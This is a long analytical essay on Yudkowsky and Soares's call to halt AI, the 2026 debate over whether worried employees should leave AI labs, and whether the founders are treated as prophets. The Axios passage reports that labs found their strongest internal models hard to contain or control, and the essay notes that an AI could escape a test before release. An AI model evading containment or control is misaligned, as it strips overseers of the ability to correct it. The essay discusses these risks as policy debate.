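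The incidents involving OpenAI's agents persuaded at least one reader whom the book had not. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* recounts how its writer found Yudkowsky's 2022 list intellectually convincing but unreal, then drifted towards more moderate views and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book.

### Which predictions can be scored?

The table sets out the main predictions in the book and in two related statements. Bensinger and colleagues made theirs in August 2025, in an introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote. Soares made his in October 2026, in an interview for Gioino (2026), *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. (A 401(k) is an American retirement account.)

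| Prediction | How to score it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "won't stay dumb forever" | Compare new systems with those of 2025 | Correct so far, most clearly in mathematics |
| Somebody will build superintelligence at some point | There is no deadline, so it can come true but cannot fail | Open |
| Nobody can reliably predict a mature AI's preferences | Publish predictions about new systems in advance and check them | Disputed |
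| AI will probably surpass every human within 20 years (Bensinger and colleagues) | Wait until 2045 | Open |
| There is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left (Soares) | Wait until October 2036 | Open |
| Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Build it | Untested |

Soares's forecast is the most useful addition, since the book had declined to say whether humanity had ten years. But a single outcome can't settle whether he is right. Suppose he means a 60% chance of extinction by 2036, and a critic says 5%. Soares would then be giving survival a 40% chance and the critic 95%, so survival would favour the critic by a factor of about 2.4. That would be useful evidence but would not refute Soares, and if humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to judge the forecast.

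Barnett and colleagues call the founders' theory unfalsifiable and compare their method to theology. That criticism is too strong for the book's central claim, which would be false if a company built superintelligence with today's methods and people survived. But the only decisive test is the act the founders want to prevent. One reader of their essay argued that a warning about something that doesn't exist yet has to rely partly on reasoning. That is fair, but it gives the founders more reason to predict how weaker systems will behave and to say in advance which results would change their minds.

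## Should people who accept the warning leave the AI companies?

Someone who works at an AI company and finds the founders' warning plausible has to decide whether to stay without waiting until 2036 to see how the forecasts turn out. Employees can resign at any time, although only governments can impose a halt. By the autumn of 2026, people who largely agreed about the danger were arguing in public about whether employees should resign.

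### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views.

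Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not say it was fake. In his account, researchers saw the hazards clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

He told Mills (2026) in the Axios interview *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said people at the company sometimes seemed too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. So when he called Anthropic irresponsible, he was objecting to the race rather than to a particular lapse.

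Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their stock. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and about how little anyone had solved, but only Coxon left. Stanciuc called their situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody in it believed that stopping would help unless others stopped too.

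Others had recently moved in the opposite direction. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team at Open Philanthropy that studied the risks of advanced AI, took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Coxon's work made models more capable, while Carlsmith's was meant to make them behave well. Someone could consistently want pretraining researchers to quit and people like Carlsmith to stay.

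### Scott Alexander's case against SURA

The position that Scott Alexander attacked that autumn leaves no room for this distinction. In an essay called "Against SURA", he coined the label for the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition in full. It has three planks, all addressed to people who already take alignment seriously:

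- Companies must stop, whether or not they expect their competitors to carry on.
- Employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is morally better than its rivals.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to keep racing.

Alexander wants a pause too. His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is for everyone, including governments, to agree on one. He thinks this probably won't happen, and that a large share of the futures in which humanity survives are ones without a global pause. His name for what people should do in those futures is Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, breaks it into four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

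1. The companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

These steps explain why Alexander thinks SURA does damage. Plan C works only if the leading companies employ people who will recognise the critical moment and insist on stopping. If everyone who worries about alignment resigns, the companies keep their computers and customers but lose those people. If the careful companies shut down instead, the lead passes to competitors who care less. Alexander also thinks SURA would make a global pause, which is its own aim, less likely.

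According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believes SURA makes sense only for someone who accepts some combination of four claims: alignment is close to hopeless without a global pause, racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever its consequences, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help bring about a pause.

The blogger Nicholas Decker supports Alexander with an economic argument. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, points out that precautions such as closer monitoring or a delay during a risky training run cost money and time. A company can afford them only if it has a lead and some power over its market. If the leaders paused now, the others would catch up, and all of them would have to take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. The economic argument does not depend on that forecast, though it is stronger if the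 lead will be worth more later. (Mechanize, the AI company whose founders criticised the book, sponsored the post. Decker says this did not influence his views.)

### What one resignation changes

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that humanity may have to survive without a global pause. But he objects to judging the effect of a few people following SURA by what it would do as a complete programme. Plan C would clearly suffer if every worried employee left. If some left and told the public why, he thinks this could help or hurt Plan C, and he expects reasonable versions of the idea to help. The world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but one person or group can concentrate on Plan A while others work on Plan C.

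Coxon's case fits this argument well. Anthropic lost one pretraining researcher who had just arrived, which did little harm to its alignment work, yet millions of people heard the warning and the company's head of alignment science confirmed it. But later resignations will attract less attention, while the harm to a safety team grows with each person who leaves. Attention also does not guarantee a change in policy, as Yudkowsky found after his TIME article reached the White House.

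How much harm to Plan C is acceptable depends on how likely Plan C was to work. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of a global pause, that humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving if one happened, and that a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 12%. The table compares someone who thinks Plan C has a 50% chance of working with someone who thinks it has a 5% chance. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

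| | Plan C works 50% of the time | Plan C works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival before the resignations | 54% | 13.5% |
| Chance afterwards, if they do no harm to Plan C | 54.8% | 15.2% |
| Fall in Plan C's chance of working that would cancel the gain | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

The first person should oppose the resignations if they would lower Plan C's chance of working from 50% to 49%. The second could accept a fall from 5% to about 3%, a loss of more than a third of the plan's value. So two people who agree that AI may well kill everyone, and agree on what resignations achieve, can still give a worried employee opposite advice. Much of their disagreement is about whether companies can solve alignment while they race. But both should oppose SURA if Alexander is right that it makes a pause less likely.

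### Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose an easy target. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version of the company plank with a plan for failure. In this version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. It moves staff to alignment and to its products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else pauses, it starts training again.

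One advantage is that the company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. A joint pause needs a definition that fits every company, which is much harder to write. Irving wants the first company to start with its own definition, then work with other companies and countries to strengthen it.

Irving also disputes Alexander's view of the game theory. A company that promises to pause if its rivals do has to judge whether they are really willing to stop. The evidence is likely to be ambiguous, and he thinks companies rarely act on evidence like that. The promise may therefore be hard to keep, even if it seems easier to get than a unilateral pause because the company gives up nothing unless its rivals agree. A company that has already stopped gives its rivals something definite to respond to.

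Irving's plan postpones this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because the company still has to decide whether the others are following or only saying that they will. If the attempt fails, the company also loses some of its lead. For example, a company that is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks while its rivals continue at the same speed loses half its lead. Supporters of Plan C would count that as a serious loss, but it is far smaller than the loss from closing the company.

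A post on the effective altruism movement's forum, *a frontier ai company should shut down*, argues for a more drastic step. It suggests that a company could put all its resources into safety research without building the most advanced models, by studying existing models and arranging access to its competitors' latest ones. It adds that Anthropic could probably do this legally because it is a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Such a company would eventually need another source of income, since customers would move to better models. Irving's version partly avoids this problem by keeping people working on products.

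The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, applies a similar idea to countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders refused and seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. This unilateral pause differs from SURA as Alexander defined it because it includes a plan for what to do if the race continues.

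### Is the fallback different from an ordinary race?

Buterin rejects Plan C even as a fallback. He compares it with a post by an American technology entrepreneur, whose tone he calls domineering and jingoistic. He thinks Alexander, by contrast, is clearly trying hard to do the right thing, but finds that the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing". Both start from the belief that powerful AI is dangerous and that our side is the good one, and conclude that our side should build it first.

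Buterin bases his objection on an idea he learned from Alexander's older essays, which distinguish weapons that work equally well for good and bad people, such as violence, from logical debate, which works better for people who are right. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test, because every company that trusts itself more than its competitors can use it as a reason to speed up. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and that Alexander has been one of his heroes since he was a teenager.

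Plan C differs from an ordinary race in its second and third steps, when the leading companies stop and work on safety. Until then, outsiders can't tell the two apart and have to trust that the companies will stop when they are ahead and under the greatest pressure to continue. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment makes this harder to believe.

The plan also needs a long enough lead. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 estimates that this lead could be less than a month. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. Supporters of Plan C can answer that AIs doing the research might complete years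 of work in a month, but people would still need time to check the results.

CA23 credits Anthropic with laying out one of the few complete plans, gaining influence over policy through commercial success, and probably improving some of its competitors' safety practices. These benefits could be real even if the lead is too short. They are reasons for a safety-minded company to exist, but they do not show that it should race at full speed.

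### Wars, nuclear weapons and militias

Alexander replied to Buterin with four analogies, which Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes:

- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both main American parties constantly lie.
- He hates war, but would not tell Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to do so while its enemies keep theirs.
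- He thinks Twitter is terrible, but does not ask honest people to leave it to the dishonest ones.

In each case, if the better side withdraws alone, it leaves the worse side in control.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out what is wrong with joining an AI race. In one of his alternatives, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that has defeated the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction so that it can seize power before a worse country does.

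Pace's analogies capture the fact that the better competitor creates the same danger as the worse one, and most of Alexander's do not. Ukraine's army does not risk killing everyone on Earth by defending the country. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in this respect, but a country can deter its enemies with them without firing one. A superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as somebody runs it, whoever built it.

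But Pace imagines a government that has already stopped the worse side and is strong enough to punish the other. That is a good comparison for lawmakers who could regulate every AI company, but it fits employees less well, because quitting does not stop any of the competitors. Pace's last example does address employees. A safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding and slightly more careful than its rival's, and Pace asks whether to stay or to quit and condemn both companies. Alexander would probably not accept this description of Anthropic, so the example is unlikely to change his mind.

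### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

Yudkowsky directs his best-known demands at governments rather than individual employees. In TIME he criticised researchers who kept working despite expecting a catastrophe, but the halt he called for is part of Plan A. In his earlier post "Death with Dignity", he also took the view, as Alexander does, that careful companies cannot remove the danger by stopping on their own.

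Soares addressed the question more directly in the autumn of 2026. In September he noted that AI company employees had quit or sounded the alarm in the previous week, and asked why the companies did not "just stop" if they were so worried. In November, under his LessWrong name, So8res (2026), he asked in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He wrote that he had no "confident answer".

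He was confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He thought Anthropic's leaders had failed to meet this standard. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper had asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not been concerned mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

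Unlike SURA, which says that stopping is the only ethical course, Soares leaves open the possibility that somebody could work at an AI company for good reasons. But he demands that the company's leaders tell the public plainly how dangerous the work is and campaign to end the race. A company could do both without any of its safety researchers leaving.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI #195* (2026), dates the sale to the next day. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the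 center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic does not deserve its reputation but disagree about what its employees should do, so signing the statement does not imply support for SURA.

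Six days later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought people could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

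OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The latter point matters because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and an AI could escape from a test before it is released.

Axios's account partly supports each side of the SURA dispute. As Alexander would expect, employees who want to hold a model back can argue for this internally only while they work at the company. But the companies kept building stronger models while those employees worked there, and the public learned of their fears from a news report.

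On 30 November Amodei published an essay rejecting a general pause, which Lifland quotes him as calling "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would make the public less dependent on people like Coxon for information about the companies.

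Amodei did offer to slow one part of the race. He proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which no company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would test a 14-day version on its own. Lifland welcomed this but wanted a longer wait. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that a 14-day wait for every new AI model from now on would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

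## Who treats the founders as prophets?

By the autumn of 2026, researchers at leading AI companies were publicly giving a version of the warning Yudkowsky had given for two decades. But people can repeat a warning without obeying the person who first gave it. Charisma in Weber's sense exists only where followers recognise it, so a headline that calls Yudkowsky a prophet is weak evidence of his charisma. People who changed their minds or their lives on his authority would be better evidence.

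Almost everyone who uses religious words for the founders means Yudkowsky. Soares usually appears as his co-author.

### Headlines and hostile essays

In September 2025, The New York Times published Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky under the headline "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". In the text, which DT Next reprinted, Roose compared Yudkowsky to a doomsday preacher and described rationalism as a movement "or a religion, depending on whom you ask". Roose was not a follower himself and saw essentially no chance that treaties would stop AI, though he gave Yudkowsky and Soares some credit for saying plainly what they believed.

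Yudkowsky resisted the profile at first because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. He agreed partly because he hoped to win people over. For the book tour, he trimmed his beard and swapped a golden top hat for a newsboy cap, which he attributed to "observer feedback". Roose adds that some of Yudkowsky's followers wish he were a more polished spokesperson, which suggests that they value his message more than they value him personally.

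In headlines, "prophet" means little more than someone who predicts disaster, as when The Spectator called him "the leading prophet of AI doom".

Other writers use religious words as an accusation. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a New Statesman essay, Watkins (2025) calls the rationalists and their offshoots "an often racist cult" and Scott Alexander a "disciple" of Yudkowsky. Alexander is a poor example of a disciple, since he recommended the founders' book without sharing its certainty and later argued with MIRI in public.

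In 2023, around the time of the TIME article, a technology blogger called Yudkowsky the chief priest of a small, radical cult within AI safety. By "priest" the blogger meant a charismatic figure who tries to take over institutions by claiming special knowledge, without demonstrating that it is sound. That nearly reverses Weber's terms, in which a priest acts by virtue of an office and the charismatic outsider is closer to a prophet. The blogger's definition also fits the founders' methods badly, because they want governments to stop AI companies and have not tried to run one.

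Duncan's hostile essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) takes the comparison furthest, with sections called "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". It describes a ceremony called Secular Solstice, which filled a Berkeley music hall one evening in December 2025 with nearly 500 people, including employees of AI organisations. There was a choir, and the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience he didn't think they were going to make it.

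Arnold started the ceremony in 2011 with nineteen friends in a New York apartment. He now helps run LessWrong and has described his role as "village priest". Duncan's account is good evidence that rationalists have rituals and a shared dread of AI, but weaker evidence that they are devoted to Yudkowsky, because Arnold started the rituals.

### What scholars have written

*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) is the closest work to a scholarly study of Yudkowsky as a prophet. It examines interviews, books and social media posts alongside the Hebrew Bible, and argues that people who make bold claims about AI's future draw, mostly without realising it, on a biblical pattern of doom and salvation. Its examples include a 2024 interview in which Yudkowsky said humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", as well as others from Altman, Musk, Hinton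 and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

In their account, some AI prophets claim the role, while journalists, businesses and politicians confer it on others. The headlines about Yudkowsky fit this account. But their category is so broad that it excludes few people. Altman qualifies partly because he says things like "we'll see in the coming years". Harari denies being a prophet, and they count this as a further resemblance because Amos denied it too. Weber read Amos's denial more narrowly, as a refusal to join the paid professional prophets. They also describe AI prophets as messengers of the AI industry, which fits Altman much better than Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the industry down.

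Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of law and religion at Yale, asks whether American law would count beliefs about AI as religious. In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025), May applies a test that a judge proposed in 1979 in a case about Transcendental Meditation:

- Do the beliefs deal with ultimate questions?
- Do they offer comprehensive answers?
- Do they come with outward signs, such as rituals or clergy?

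May thinks effective altruism and rationalism pass, but finds the last question hardest because neither movement has trained clergy. Their closest thing to a ritual is a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income. May concludes that policymakers should listen to these groups as they would to Quakers on war, knowing where the advice comes from. But to show that the beliefs are comprehensive, May relies heavily on the theory that we live in a computer simulation, and the founders don't use that theory in their case for a halt.

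In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School worries that prophecies of doom backfire by making AI seem powerful and inevitable. He compares Yudkowsky to Jonah, whose prediction of destruction only made people more devoted. One example is a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's voice assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, apparently to make viewers want one. In a small survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, however, people who read Yudkowsky's TIME article became more worried about AI. Jonah is also an odd choice, because in the Bible the people of Nineveh believe him, change their ways and survive, which is what Yudkowsky hopes for.

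Writers on Silicon Valley use Weber mostly to explain Elon Musk. In *The Cult of the Founders*, Farrell (2023) argued that Musk was failing at Twitter because he was a prophet trying to do a priest's job. A prophet can inspire extraordinary effort in a devoted few, but a large company needs predictable rules and has to keep users and advertisers who don't worship its owner. Farrell suspected that other entrepreneurs cheered Musk on because they had set out to change the world and ended up dealing with memos and personnel departments. He called the theory half-developed and was not completely convinced by it. The scholar Dominik Zelinski also applies Weber to Musk in *The scent of Musk*, a podcast by Roscoe and McGowan.

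Musk could rewrite Twitter's rules because he owned the company, but Yudkowsky has no such power over Anthropic. Still, one of Farrell's signs of a prophet is that followers treat sudden changes of policy as inspired, and this is easy to check in Yudkowsky's case. When MIRI gave up most of its research for a political campaign, many supporters welcomed the change but still questioned its staffing and its reports to donors. They treated MIRI as a charity that had to justify its plans.

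Research on AI safety as a community uses concepts other than Weber's. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the field develops and spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. Such trust can gather around one person, but it can also spread among colleagues and funders with no common leader. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) starts from Weber's three types of authority but applies them to AI systems, not to people who warn about AI.

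No published study appears to apply Weber's concepts of charisma and routinization to AI safety. Describing Yudkowsky and Soares in Weber's terms is therefore largely an interpretation, based on evidence from people who were asking other questions.

### Readers who take Yudkowsky's word

Some readers openly defer to Yudkowsky. After he published "Death with Dignity" in 2022, one wrote that if he and MIRI thought doom was the most likely outcome, the reader did too, because MIRI's reasoning had seemed very good whenever the reader could examine it. Another wanted any idea for solving alignment to satisfy an imaginary Yudkowsky on their shoulder, and had none that did. A third said that the post and a technical report had finally convinced them to work on alignment.

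Deference to Yudkowsky is common enough to have provoked a rebuttal. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that his record of predictions is worse than people assume. The post grew out of its author's reading of old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists. The author later acknowledged that it did not explain how they had found their examples, which makes it harder to judge whether the examples are typical.

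In the 2022 discussion, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues said that Yudkowsky could be wrong, and that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower p(doom) than he did. The colleague gave no figures. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, and 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. Both are far below the 99.5% that Yudkowsky once gave Roose, though the survey covered AI researchers in general and is only a rough guide to the views of alignment researchers.

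Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was exceptionally good at capturing attention but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted. Weber reserved the word "authority" for people whose commands others obey, so on this description Yudkowsky has had great influence but little authority. Some of the people he inspired went to build AI at the companies he wants to shut down. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence.

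Some readers want more direction than he gives them. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people with links to abusive or very strange groups that formed around the rationalist community. Several said that the Sequences, the essays that first drew rationalists together, supply the raw material for a cult. The essays seem to promise that readers can learn to think better and join a small elite that will shape the future of humanity. Newcomers then look for a trustworthy authority to perfect their minds and give them a role in shaping that future.

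But according to Brennan, Yudkowsky shows little interest in running a cult. He stays out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. The groups that went badly wrong had other leaders, or no single leader. Brennan is a rationalist who knows many of the people involved, which allowed unusually frank interviews but may also have made the account more sympathetic. If the account is accurate, Yudkowsky differs from Weber's prophets, who demanded more obedience than people gave them, because some of his readers offer more than he asks for.

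Yudkowsky's ideas may explain his following better than his personality does. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a message to Metz, a journalist, compares him with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose work fits a story about technology as religion much better. Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit brand from MIRI in 2012, and the event faded from view. The writer doubts that Yudkowsky is much more charismatic than Kurzweil and attributes his following to the philosophical content of his work. This is reasonable if charisma means charm, but Weber's concept includes a belief that someone has exceptional insight, which readers can form from essays alone.

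### Careers, donations and marches

Mike Blume, whom Brennan interviewed, was depressed and unemployed when he joined a group house for young rationalists. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. Brennan writes that the community helped him learn real skills and become less depressed. Blume was responding to a cause and to the friends he lived with at least as much as to Yudkowsky.

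The community is also a way to find work. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), a New York Times article, cites the AI researcher Sonia Joseph, who considers gatherings such as MATS a more important way into AI safety than academia. MATS is a mentoring programme that meets each summer at a rationalist conference centre in Berkeley. People who attend may believe the warning, want a job, or both.

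Donations are just as hard to interpret, because someone can pay for MIRI's campaign without deferring to Yudkowsky. Peter Thiel, an early funder, has turned against Yudkowsky. Canopy Forum reports that in lectures that ended in October 2025, Thiel said the Antichrist would be a figure like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

The proposed march on Washington is a more direct test, because the pledge page states the founders' central claim in full. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies pledge page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, about 1% of the 100,000 the march needs. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence has more than a hundred times as many signatures, though signing is much easier than travelling to a march. Some of the people who pledged weren't followers. One commenter on *Conditional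 Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, and suspected that more people would join if the page did not present the march as one for believers.

Protests so far have drawn mixed crowds. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* describes most of the protesters as the "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" type. But *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes* announces another protest and quotes Alexander's estimate that about half the participants come from groups opposed to data centres. Soares spoke at the previous protest. *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil*, a New York vigil named after and inspired by the book, attracted 24 people.

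In July 2026 the writer Robin Sloan marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) explains that the march appealed because it made one precise demand: the head of every major AI company should promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general. The demand is much weaker than the halt the founders call for, since it leaves the decision to the companies.

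Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued in 2025 that AI safety still had no charismatic leader. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunity. Its candidates for leader are Hinton, whose warning soon dropped out of the news, and Timnit Gebru, who exposed biases in AI systems while at Google; it does not consider Yudkowsky.

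The analysis came out before the founders' book, and the movement it describes includes people worried about wrongful arrests and lost jobs. Yudkowsky could therefore be charismatic to some rationalists without being the leader such a movement needs. The analysis used Greta Thunberg as its model for that leader, a few months before Thiel grouped Yudkowsky with her.

### Is "prophecy" an answer?

Calling an argument prophecy does not refute it. The reviewer in The Argument wrote that when a book claims the companies' plans will kill everyone, "the only question that matters" is whether the claim is correct. Watkins largely avoids that question. The New Statesman essay attributes Yudkowsky's work to a fear of death, points to the loss of his 19-year-old brother in 2004, and then says that its writer cannot tell whether AI will kill us all.

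Critics can use the label and still address the argument. In Lawfare, Kraus mentions the New York Times's nickname for Yudkowsky and then examines his case. Barnett and colleagues complain that the AI safety community has a "central figure" but no central argument, but they devote their essay to answering the book. Konstantinou allows that critics may be right to call Yudkowsky a "techno-cult leader", but thinks dismissing him would be a mistake. By contrast, one LessWrong reader's brother decided not to worry about AI at all because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist with a "culty" air.

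*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by a student of philosophy and religious studies, argues that predictions of AI doom parallel religious stories and that this should make them at least somewhat less credible. The student is 95% confident of this but doesn't know how much less credible they should be. The argument has some merit, because people have often predicted the end of the world and so may find such stories attractive whether or not the evidence is good.

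But the resemblance doesn't show how large a particular danger is. May mentions the evangelist Billy Graham, who predicted in 1951 that the world would end within two years. Graham was wrong, but nuclear war was a real danger, and people had to estimate the risk from facts about weapons and governments. The long record of failed predictions is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

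Weber's concept doesn't settle whether the warning is true, since Yudkowsky could be right or wrong with any number of devoted followers. Recognition matters, though, when people cite the number of believers as evidence. If a hundred researchers have each examined the arguments and concluded that AI will probably kill everyone, their agreement is some evidence that it will. If they believe it because they trust Yudkowsky, they add little to his own opinion, and anyone deciding what to believe has to examine his reasons. The same is true of a hundred employees who are calm because they trust Amodei.

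## What else could explain the turn?

Yudkowsky and Soares could have turned against the field for reasons that have little to do with charisma. AI was advancing quickly, the public had begun to listen, and many social movements have a radical wing that makes their other members look reasonable. Weber didn't explain when a challenge to officials begins, so an explanation of the timing competes with his theory only if it also explains why people accept the challenger's message.

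### An old warning and a new demand

The founders may only have repeated an old view more loudly. This is largely true of their warning, as Yudkowsky has thought since about 2003 that AI smarter than people would be dangerous unless somebody solved alignment. But their remedy changed several times. The table combines the history in MIRI's 2024 strategy statement with what Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" and TIME.

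| Date | What the founders or their institute wanted to do |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
| About 2003 | Find out how to make such AI friendly |
| 2006–2012 | Build communities concerned with human survival and clear thinking |
| 2013–2020 | Do alignment research |
| June 2022 | Align one AI well enough to stop anyone else from building a deadly one |
| March 2023 | Halt large training runs everywhere, with no end date |

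The decisive change therefore came between June 2022 and March 2023. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just "decide not to build AGI", and he mentioned a complete worldwide stop to hardware and software progress only to show why restraint would fail. By March 2023 he was asking governments for something close to that stop.

His 2022 remedy partly resembled the plan Scott Alexander now defends for Anthropic, in which a careful group builds powerful AI first and uses its position to prevent a disaster. The companies kept a version of that idea after the founders had dropped it. This fits poorly with the theory that the founders only became more outspoken, and with any claim that they returned to an original message.

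They still don't want to give up superintelligence for ever. MIRI's statement says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed it. They want the halt to last only until people understand AI far better.

### Did the evidence change their minds?

If new evidence caused the turn, other informed people, including those without followers, should have grown more worried at about the same time. The founders should also become less worried when the news is good. Weber's pattern doesn't predict either of these.

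The evidence on AI's progress did change. The models that surprised some of MIRI's staff also made them think it more plausible that someone could build world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence. The median answer was nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher said 52.

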